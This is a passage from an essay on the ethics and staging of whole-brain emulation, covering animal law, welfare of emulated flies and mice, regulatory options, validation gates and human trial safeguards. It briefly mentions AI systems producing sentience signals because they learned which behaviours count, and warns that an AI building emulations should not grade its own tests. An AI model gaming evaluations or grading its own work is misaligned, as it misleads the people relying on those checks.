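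These numbers are small by the standards of animal research. Great Britain alone records more than two million procedures on living animals a year. But a fair test needs new animals in every round, and breeding genetically altered mice also produces surplus animals, which laboratories usually kill.

EU Directive 2010/63 and the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 both cover vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Researchers therefore need permission to give electric shocks to a mouse, but not to a fly or a worm. A newer UK law, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, includes crabs and lobsters but not insects, and it concerns government policy rather than laboratories. In the US, as Chomanski points out, the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, although laboratories with federal health funding must follow other rules that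 cover them.

Zebrafish are a borderline case. The directive protects fish larvae once they can feed themselves, which the EU takes to be five days after fertilisation for zebrafish. Researchers usually record them at about that age. A team could avoid the rules by recording a day earlier, but the fish would be much the same, so it would be better to treat the whole project as if the rules applied.

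Both the directive and the 1986 Act rest on three principles: replacement, reduction and refinement.

**Replacement** means using a living animal only if nothing else will answer the question. Emulation researchers can often use existing brain maps and recordings, and can study human ion channels in tissue that surgeons have removed.

**Reduction** means using fewer animals. Researchers could film a mouse's habits, teach it a maze route, record its neurons and finally scan its brain, so that three or four tests require only one death. But using too few animals can make a test uninformative. In the two-odour memory test, even a perfect score with four flies would happen by luck one time in 16, so the flies would have died for almost no evidence.

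**Refinement** means causing less suffering. Researchers can train mice with food instead of shocks, and preserve their brains while the mice are under deep anaesthesia. Flies can learn to associate an odour with sugar, but they learn this well only when hungry, so researchers must choose between giving them some shocks and keeping them somewhat hungry. Varied cages are an easy improvement because they are better for the mice and also make them differ more from one another, which helps the tests.

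### Treating an emulated mouse like a mouse

According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg's 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation proposes assuming that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original" and treating it accordingly. By this rule, if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be safe than sorry.

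In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that evidence could overturn the assumption, such as electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's. Something like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was probably not conscious, but it would worry Sandberg more because the model would be closer to a real brain.

Sandberg doesn't think every neural network deserves this caution. The question first came up when Sandberg switched off an office computer and realised that this had deleted a network. Sandberg decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria people crush when they walk across a floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

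Sandberg's best-known practical proposal is the virtual painkiller. In an emulation, researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, whereas real painkillers wear off, have side effects and rarely remove all pain.

This would help, but animals can suffer in other ways, as Ars Technica points out. A mouse can be frightened, thirsty or lonely. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg wants virtual animals to have a good quality of life, which may mean making their surroundings less boring.

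Blocking pain also makes the emulation less accurate. People who can't feel pain injure themselves without noticing, and an emulated mouse without pain might be unusually bold. Testers could block pain in most tests and repeat a few harmless ones without the block to see whether the results change. They could block pain throughout the odour memory test, because the original animal received the shocks and the emulation only has to choose between two smells.

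### The better the test, the stronger the claim

An emulation is useful because it reproduces the causes of an animal's behaviour, and under Sandberg's rule that resemblance is also the reason to protect it. The ideal subject for testing an anxiety drug would be an emulated mouse whose fear circuits work exactly like the original's, but this is also the subject researchers should be most reluctant to frighten. They could frighten a crude model without moral concern, but they would learn little about the drug.

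The dilemma disappears if software can't feel anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told the Harvard Political Review that a simulated animal doesn't feel, just as a simulated waterfall isn't wet, and *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* mentions the neuroscientist Anil Seth's similar view that consciousness belongs to living systems. But nobody can currently show that they are right, and if they are wrong, the emulations will be the ones harmed.

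Most good tests of fidelity needn't cause pain, which in practice limits the conflict between testing an emulation and avoiding harm to it. An emulated fly can choose left or right, groom its antennae or turn in a circle while testers watch its internal compass. An emulated mouse can run a maze for food.

Tests that deliberately push an emulated brain towards failure are hard to justify, but they can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, as Marder's work on crabs showed. Testers could run them on parts of a brain instead. An emulated visual system on its own is much less likely to suffer than a whole emulated mouse, and the tests would still reveal wrong settings in it.

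Testers also have options that no animal laboratory has. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests that the differences between digital and biological research subjects may create opportunities, as well as problems, for respecting their moral status. For example, testers can watch every neuron in an emulation, stop it within a fraction of a second and restore a state saved before anything went wrong.

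### What could go wrong in an emulation but not in an animal?

Failed emulations may be the most likely to suffer. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants that scientists have deliberately engineered with mental and emotional deficits. The machines would experience their own defects, and they would have no representative on any ethics committee.

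In an emulated mouse, one wrong assumption about a receptor could cause neurons that normally dampen pain to amplify it instead. If the virtual stomach sent no signals, the mouse might stay hungry however much it ate. A living mouse with faults this serious would soon die, or a technician would kill it, but the emulation would continue until somebody stopped it.

Sandberg's rule would give the least protection to emulations whose activity is least like a real mouse's, because such differences count as evidence against consciousness. But strange activity doesn't rule out suffering, and a very inaccurate emulation has little scientific value anyway. Researchers should therefore add to the rule and treat such activity as a reason to stop the run.

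Most of the failures would occur before any official test, so rules that covered only the final tests would miss almost all of the emulations' possible experience. Suppose a builder tries 1,000 variants of a mouse emulation and runs each for ten simulated minutes. That is about a week of possible experience, nearly all of it in versions that the builder will discard. An AI that tried a million variants for ten minutes each would create about 19 years of possible experience.

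Fast emulations are harder to supervise. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster than real time, a fault that began when the staff went home could last almost 14 simulated months before they returned ten hours later.

Copying raises a different problem, which is whether hurting 100 identical copies of a mouse causes 100 pains or one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes the ease and speed of exact copying as one of the most basic features of software. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) lists the status of parallel copies among the questions that Sandberg's paper raises. Testers can decide what to do without settling the question. If the copies go through exactly the same events, the other 99 add no information, so there is no reason to run them. If random noise makes the copies differ, they have different experiences, and each one should count.

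Deleting an emulated mouse seems less serious than hurting it. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it can involve suffering and partly because it permanently ends experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only what happened since the backup. Even deleting the last copy is no worse than painlessly killing a laboratory mouse, which the law allows. It would be much worse to keep a suffering emulation running because switching it off felt like killing.

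BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that, if it is wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, there could be a growing number of "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure. This problem is less serious with emulated mice.

Pausing an emulated animal is probably harmless if it experiences nothing during the pause. But a mouse paused while in pain would still be in pain when it restarted, so testers should save states when the animal is calm.

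### Can flies suffer?

The law does not cover flies, but the evidence that they might feel pain has grown stronger. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed research on six groups of insects using eight criteria for pain, including having sensors for harmful stimuli, weighing harm against reward, and responding less to injury after receiving a painkiller. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six. An earlier review found that crabs and their relatives met five, and the UK recognised them as sentient in the 2022 Act.

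Other evidence comes from how insects respond to ambiguous odours. Researchers teach an insect that one odour predicts food and another predicts something unpleasant, then offer it a mixture of the two. Bees and fruit flies that have just been shaken are more likely to respond as if the mixture predicts something unpleasant. In mammals, researchers often take this kind of pessimism as a sign of low mood. Flies can also learn to associate a sight with a punishment that comes after a delay, and a distraction during the delay disrupts the learning. In people, similar learning seems to depend on awareness.

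None of this proves that flies feel anything, since an unconscious system could in principle do all of it. The philosopher Birch calls flies "sentience candidates", meaning there is a realistic enough possibility that they are sentient that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that matter morally, such as pain and pleasure. Birch counts all adult insects and adult vertebrates as candidates, but considers worms only a priority for further research. Birch also wants more investigation of fish larvae.

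Birch would also treat a neuron-by-neuron emulation of a fly, fish or mouse as a candidate for sentience if it shows the behaviour that made the original animal a candidate. Birch also warns that designers or AI systems may learn which behaviours count as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. A similar problem applies to emulations, because a network trained on films of flies might nurse an injured leg only because real flies do. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of sentience if it comes from the brain model than if it comes from a trained controller like the digital sphinx's decoder.

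Nobody can know how an emulated mouse will behave until they have run it, and the first run might already cause it pain. Precautions should therefore depend on what the model contains as well as on what it does.

### The argument over virtual flies

After the male fly map was released in September 2026, demonstrations quickly became a contest for attention. Mineault reports that people made virtual flies trade cryptocurrency and watch a stream of short videos. Some observers were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. The Doom version used dopamine signals for damage, which makes that concern easier to understand.

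Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations with available code lack even a full loop from sensation to movement.

Mineault is probably right about these models. Shiu and colleagues' model has no hunger, learning or lasting state that could amount to distress. Stimulating a neuron that would signal punishment in a living fly doesn't punish the model, because it has almost none of the things that punishment normally changes. Asis's model is a little closer, because it can learn from punishment. But learning to avoid something isn't enough to show suffering, and the rest of the model is as simple as Shiu and colleagues'.

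These reasons will get weaker as the models improve. Mineault says people are already experimenting with more realistic learning. Suffering would be much more plausible in a model that met Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for a brain emulation, with full plasticity and several interacting neuromodulators. It would be reasonable to start considering the welfare of virtual flies at that point.

Ars Technica also argues for treating emulated animals well because people will need the practice before they emulate a person. This argument doesn't depend on whether today's virtual flies feel anything.

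### A ban, lawsuits or licences?

*Artificial suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Researchers would meanwhile develop better evidence and use it to refine the ban. Metzinger's main fear is an explosion of suffering that goes unnoticed. In a Sentience Institute interview, *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he argues that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should always err on the side of caution.

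The case for a ban is stronger for emulation than for most AI, because emulation deliberately copies the systems that make animals suffer. It is also clearer what the ban would cover, because neuron-by-neuron models of flies, fish and mice are easy to identify. Birch points out that nobody knows which ordinary AI systems might be sentient, so a ban on ordinary AI would have to include either nearly all systems or an odd selection of them.

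The word "knowingly" weakens the proposed ban, because a researcher who was sure that software can't feel would not knowingly be risking anything, even if that belief were wrong. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes the more basic objection that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. A ban would also rule out emulations that might have spared living animals.

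Chomanski argues that emulations are vulnerable because their creators control their bodies, their surroundings and whether they exist at all. Whether it is acceptable to create one therefore depends on how people can be expected to use that power. It would be acceptable if everyone were perfectly just, but because they are not, institutions have to make it in people's own interests to treat emulations well.

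Chomanski suggests that human emulations could pay competing companies to protect them. Because mice can't sign contracts, Chomanski would let outsiders sue on behalf of animals and keep part of the damages. This would give laboratories a reason to avoid abuse and outsiders a reason to look for it. But the people who sue would profit from abuse, and might even want it to happen. Chomanski suggests that liability insurers might help to limit this problem.

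Lawsuits could protect emulated animals only if courts could tell what counted as abuse and outsiders could find out about it. An emulated mouse mistreated on a private server would have no visible injuries. Other measures would therefore have to provide rules defining abuse and records of how the animals were treated.

In work on lab-grown brain tissue, Birch proposes ethical review of all research on sentience candidates, weighing the expected harms against the benefits, as many countries already require for animals. For artificial candidates, Birch prefers to license companies that agree to a code of practice. They might have to justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many candidates they create and publicly report any behaviour that would suggest sentience in an animal. Birch wants such rules in place ahead of the technology, and would let citizens' assemblies judge whether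 they are proportionate.

Chomanski doubts that review boards work well, since there is little good evidence that they protect research subjects, and animal law often goes unenforced. This criticism is fair, but it is a better argument for allowing lawsuits as well as requiring licences than for doing without licences. If laboratories had to keep a record of every run, outsiders could base lawsuits on those records.

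Licences seem the best of the three options for flies and mice, provided they cover development as well as the final tests. A ban would make more sense if early emulations showed signs of distress that nobody could explain or prevent.

### Would emulations spare living animals?

Supporters of emulation often reply that virtual animals could replace real ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) describes an emulation as "the ideal lab animal". Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told the Harvard Political Review that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones.

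That advantage could also make things worse. Suppose an experiment would use $M$ living mice or $E$ runs of an emulated one, and each would suffer equally if it could suffer at all. If $p$ is the probability that the emulation can suffer, using it causes less expected suffering only if

$$pE < M$$

If 1,000 runs replaced 50 mice, the emulation would be better only if $p$ were below 5%. With only 50 runs, it would be better at any $p$ below 100%. The case for replacement therefore depends on researchers not running far more experiments just because they are cheap. Virtual painkillers that removed nine tenths of the suffering would make 1,000 runs better than 50 mice as long as $p$ was below 50%.

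Copies of one mouse also can't replace a group of different mice. A thousand runs of the same emulation would show in detail how that mouse responds to a drug, but not whether other mice respond the same way. Researchers would have to scan more mice to find that out. And much animal research concerns tumours, infections or poisons, which affect organs that a brain emulation doesn't include.

The reduction in animal use would also come late. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has acknowledged that researchers can't replace animals with simulations until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on living animals. A programme that used 660 mice would make up for their deaths in about eight months if the resulting emulation replaced 1,000 mice a year in brain research, but would never do so if it failed.

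The Harvard Political Review raises the opposite worry, that strict rules for virtual animals might encourage scientists to keep using living ones. An experiment on an emulated mouse should not be harder to get approved than the same experiment on a real one. Even someone certain that the emulation could feel pain should prefer using it to using a real mouse if its pain can be switched off without spoiling the result.

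Replacing laboratory animals is a good reason to use an accurate emulation once it exists, but a weaker reason to start developing one, because animals will certainly die in the process and the benefits may never come.

### Limits for each species

The limits in the table would apply to whole-brain models that can learn and that include neuromodulators. For simpler models, such as today's virtual flies, researchers would only need to record what they did with them.

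| Emulation | Tests to avoid | When to stop a run | Who reviews the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | None for now, though researchers should record any use of harmful stimuli | When the test is finished | The laboratory itself |
| Zebrafish larva | Repeated shocks; long confinement | Seizure-like activity, or escape attempts that continue after the threat has gone | The committee that reviews work on living fish |
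| Fruit fly | Injury, damaging heat and long starvation; punishment where a sugar reward would do | Seizure-like activity, or punishment signals stronger or longer than in living flies | A laboratory committee with at least one outside member |
| Mouse | Anything a committee would refuse for a living mouse; long isolation; fear tests where a maze would do | Any of the signs above, or persistent hunger, sleeplessness or signs of fear | An independent panel that can inspect the software and halt the work |

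Existing law provides a useful upper limit on how much an emulated mouse should be allowed to suffer. The EU directive generally forbids procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved. Builders of an emulated mouse should have to show that they can relieve its pain before they run the whole brain for more than a few seconds.

People judge pain in living mice partly from their faces and posture, which a crude virtual body may not reproduce. The software should therefore monitor the emulated neurons and stop the run automatically if their activity passes a threshold that suggests pain, especially when an AI is trying variants faster than people can follow. Builders can set these thresholds from existing recordings, without hurting more living mice.

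The panel would need to see the secret tests before they begin. Panels that review animal research already handle confidential information, so this needn't reveal the tests to the builders. The panel should set limits on the number of runs and their total simulated time, including the runs used to fit the model. Otherwise a laboratory could run a million uncounted variants and then keep to every limit in its ten official tests.

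## Should a human attempt wait for the animals?

Even strict staging needn't hold up research on human brains. One team could build microscopes for human tissue while another was still testing flies, and only the first scan of a whole person would have to wait for the animal tests.

### What could people do instead?

Researchers could work on every species at once and attempt a human as soon as the tools were ready. If the animal work exposed a fault before the human attempt, it would protect the volunteer just as testing the species in sequence would, but the fault might not appear in time. A company with impatient investors might also have its human scanner ready just as its first emulated mouse failed, and persuade itself that the problem was specific to mice.

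Another option is to skip animals and study human cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, describes growing neurons from stem cells, stimulating them, preserving them and measuring their molecules. It puts the cost of a million such measurements at about $100 million. These experiments could reveal a wrong rule for how human neurons respond or learn, but not faults that appear only when a whole brain is emulated. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a head.

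Surgeons could also replace part of a brain first. Bamford notes in *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* that prostheses for brain parts could conceivably lead to the transfer of a whole mind. A patient with an emulated piece of hippocampus could say what felt different, and doctors could switch the device off. This might catch faults in memory or mood that no mouse could report. But the rest of the brain might learn to compensate for a bad device and hide its errors. Doctors would also have good reason to implant one only where the patient's tissue was already damaged, leaving no healthy original to compare it with.

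Finally, people could have their brains preserved now and wait. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) includes freezing brains in liquid nitrogen among the approaches technologists are exploring. Preservation doesn't reveal errors in emulation, but it lets a person avoid the early, faulty versions. The risk is that preservation loses something no later technology can restore. Researchers could test for this by training mice, preserving them exactly as they would preserve people, and checking years later whether emulations made from the stored brains remember the training. Someone who would otherwise be buried might reasonably choose preservation before the result is known.

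None of these options replaces animal tests. Human cells and implants can reveal problems specific to people, but only tests on whole animals can show whether the entire process works, from scan to behaviour.

### Is the delay worth it?

In the early years, a shortage of chips would exclude far more people from emulation than a year of mouse tests would. By the memo's estimate, one emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. About 60 million people die each year, and all the AI chips in the memo's forecast for the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 people.

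Delay could matter more in an emergency in which governments paused AI development until emulations of trusted people could help make it safe. The memo describes this as the best case for hurrying, but gives only a 1% chance that such a pause would happen and that emulations would be useful in this way.

The memo's method gives a rough idea of what waiting would cost. Suppose a human emulation takes 12 months with a mouse stage and nine without, and the pause has a one in four chance of collapsing in every three months. The chance that it lasts long enough is then

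$$0.75^3 \approx 42\% \text{ without the mouse stage}, \qquad 0.75^4 \approx 32\% \text{ with it}$$

Skipping the mice raises the chance of finishing in time by about 11 percentage points, the largest gain possible at any steady rate of collapse. But a botched human emulation wouldn't help anyone. If fixing a fault found in mice took another three months, skipping them would make a first attempt more likely to succeed in time only if the chance of such a fault was below about 31%. Nobody has good reason to be that confident in an untested method.

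Emulating flies is most useful for finding out cheaply which details matter and whether the tests can detect a bad emulation. By Schons's estimate, the whole small-animal stage would cost about $100 million, compared with tens of billions for a human. The objection that we learn little about people from flies is partly right. The synapses that change when a fly learns are unlike those in a human cortex, so spending a decade perfecting emulated flies would be a waste.

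Mice are a better guide, and anyone who can afford to scan a person can afford to scan 60 mice first. By the memo's volumes, 60 mouse brains contain about 30,000 cubic millimetres of tissue, one fortieth of a human brain.

False confidence is a more serious problem. Eon's virtual fly couldn't learn, but after its release the company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, argued that emulating a mouse had become a question of scale rather than kind. The Carboncopies Foundation fears that exaggerated claims could make the field lose its funding and public trust, as cold fusion did after 1989.

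Even an honest pass at the mouse stage could mislead a regulator into relaxing before anyone had tested language or values. Skipping the animals would leave the regulator with even less evidence. It would be better to publish a list of what each stage did not test, and to treat success with mice as permission to apply for a human trial, with no presumption that the trial will go ahead.

### Would partial progress speed up AI?

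*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, also on LessWrong, argues that any project close to emulating a person would already have learned enough about how brains work to help others build dangerous AI. Emulating animals first might make this worse, because it deliberately produces partial results and shows everyone that they work.

One commenter on the post agrees with this but defends wiring maps. The commenter argues that small studies have probably already measured whatever a whole-brain map would show about how the cortex learns, but that a map could help researchers find the circuits behind innate drives such as compassion, which might be useful for making AI safe. The post's author isn't sure whether mapping alone would speed up AI, but replies that funders have a poor record of telling safe research from harmful research.

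The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because recent AI owes so little to neuroscience. This rough calculation, made with help from the AI model Claude, could be badly wrong if brains hold a major insight that AI developers lack. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers a broader case for holding back neuroscience and imaging until the risks are clearer, but notes that most other uses of both are good.

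A human attempt without animals would need the same knowledge of how neurons learn, so the argument gives little reason to prefer one. It does favour preservation, which needs almost none of that knowledge. The commenter worries much less about what an animal knows than about how it works out something new. By that standard, testing whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze is fairly harmless, but the learning rules that let it master a new maze might be worth keeping confidential.

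### How long would the tests take if AI did the research?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks how soon a human emulation could follow artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Designing the software might then take days. The physical work would take much longer:

- **Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change:** 3 to 12 months, since each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature.
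- **Testing on mice:** 2 to 4 months, with at least one mouse and probably one or two rounds of corrections.
- **Scanning a person:** 2 to 4 months, including several weeks of chemical preparation that no amount of equipment can shorten.

The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, which assumes that everything works the first time and that the team has roughly $10 billion of equipment. According to the memo, over 12 months is more realistic, and a cautious team might add monkeys.

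Its allowance for mice is too short for a thorough test. A mouse takes about two months to grow up, and the experiments on how identical mice become different lasted around three months. To check old memories, researchers must also teach the mouse something months before the scan. A good test animal would therefore be about six months old when scanned, and AI couldn't shorten that wait, though it could film a thousand mice at once.

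Researchers could avoid most of this delay by starting early. While the AI was still working out how neurons behave, they could raise, train and film a group of mice, preserve the brains and keep the records sealed. If they started another group every month, they would not have to wait half a year for new animals after a method failed. However, more mice would die, some for tests that never took place.

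Faults that develop slowly are harder to deal with. Two years of simulated life would take nearly five months at five times real time, the highest speed the memo expects for a human emulation. An emulated mouse might run faster, and researchers could compare it with existing records of ageing mice. But finding out how living mice of the same strain respond to a new experience over two years would still take two years.

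Existing plans allow less time. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon aims to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* called this "an ambitious timeline, to put it mildly", and pointed to the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. That map took nine years to make, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025).

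Scanning has become faster since then, but is still far too slow. In March 2026 Eon said it had scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and was adding one a month, and that the rate was rising. At one cubic millimetre a month, scanning a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take more than 40 years. To finish within two years, Eon would have to scan about 20 times as fast on average, and even then would have no time left to trace the neurons or build the model. More microscopes could provide much of that speed. Schons, whom the memo quotes, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

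Under strict staging, Eon's speed wouldn't matter yet, because its fly emulation can't learn and no one has shown that it matches any individual fly. The company would be moving on to mice without having passed a serious test on flies.

### What should the gates be?

No agreed standard exists. The Carboncopies Foundation has called for one and says there isn't yet consensus on a full list of success criteria. Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards to include a recommended minimum set of tests.

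The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains whose workings the organisers already know. This would make a good first exercise because the organisers can see exactly where a reconstruction went wrong, and it uses no animals.

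The table sketches one possible set of gates for the animals.

| Gate | Result required | Result that halts the programme | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | The model predicts how neurons respond to stimulation in new worms, including mutants that can't release neuropeptides normally, and clearly beats a model with shuffled wiring. | A model with every measurable detail still fails, and nobody can find out why. Fly research may continue, but nobody may apply to scan a person. | Neuroscientists with no stake in the project |
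| Fly | Working from scans alone, one frozen method passes the behaviour tests, matches at least 5 of 10 flies to their records and recovers at least 15 of 20 memories. A second laboratory gets the same result. | The method fails again on a second set of flies, even if emulations fitted to recordings pass. | Independent testers, who publish every result |
| Mouse | Emulations of 60 mice of different strains and ages show no serious failure and keep both old and recent memories. The same method predicts recordings from living human tissue. | A serious failure has no proven cause, staff can't relieve an emulation's distress, or its character drifts in a way that living mice's does not. | A public regulator, advised by the testers and the animal-welfare panel |

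Requiring a successful worm emulation before a human attempt wouldn't delay work on flies. But if researchers fully measured a worm and still couldn't predict what it would do, that would cast doubt on the idea that people can copy a brain from its parts.

A halt should last until someone has found the cause, corrected it and passed the same gate with new animals. The builders and their investors should have no vote at any gate, and an AI that built the emulations shouldn't choose or grade the tests. Even if emulations of 60 mice succeeded, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as 5%, so the regulator would also have to decide whether a volunteer may accept that risk, along with the unknown risks specific to people.

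### What must a human trial add?

Unlike an animal, a person can consent to a brain scan, but that consent isn't enough. In Bradley and Saad's story, thousands of volunteers eagerly let a company scan their brains. The company uses the scans to make an emulation, Emma, then deceives her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memory when she chooses badly and sells access to her copies. The volunteers could not have agreed to this treatment on her behalf.

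Before the scan, a volunteer should decide which tests are acceptable, whether anyone may copy the emulation, what should happen if it is damaged, and who may speak for it. Once the emulation can understand these questions, it should get to answer them for itself.

The emulated person also needs the power to stop the run. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the run and destroy the backups, but that operators and regulations might differ on whether to allow it. The rules should be settled before the scan. A request to pause should take effect at once, and the person should be able to make it without speaking, because their speech may have failed. A guardian chosen by the volunteer should also be able to pause the run.

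A request for permanent deletion is harder to handle, because the wish to die might be a symptom of a fault in the emulation. Independent doctors should review the request by a fixed deadline, and nobody should restart the emulation in the meantime unless it has agreed to take part in the review.

The trial should start with sessions of a few minutes and lengthen them only if the results are good. According to the memo, slightly wrong learning rules could leave someone recognisable but altered, much as long-term drug use can. Such a change might take months to appear, so a year of experience seems a sensible minimum for the trial. During that year the emulated person should have no copies, no job and no control over anything important.

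At the memo's central price of $40,000 an hour, a year at normal speed would cost about $350 million. Running five times faster would cut the cost to $70 million and the time to ten weeks, but it would make it hard for the person to talk to family, who are among those most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Running the emulation would still cost money after the trial ended, and a bankrupt company might leave the person paused indefinitely. Before the scan, the operator should put enough money in trust to keep the emulation running for many years. Linssen and Koene also suggest letting emulated people own the hardware they run on and making clear who is liable for defects in the model. Nobody should scan a second person until the first person's trial is over.
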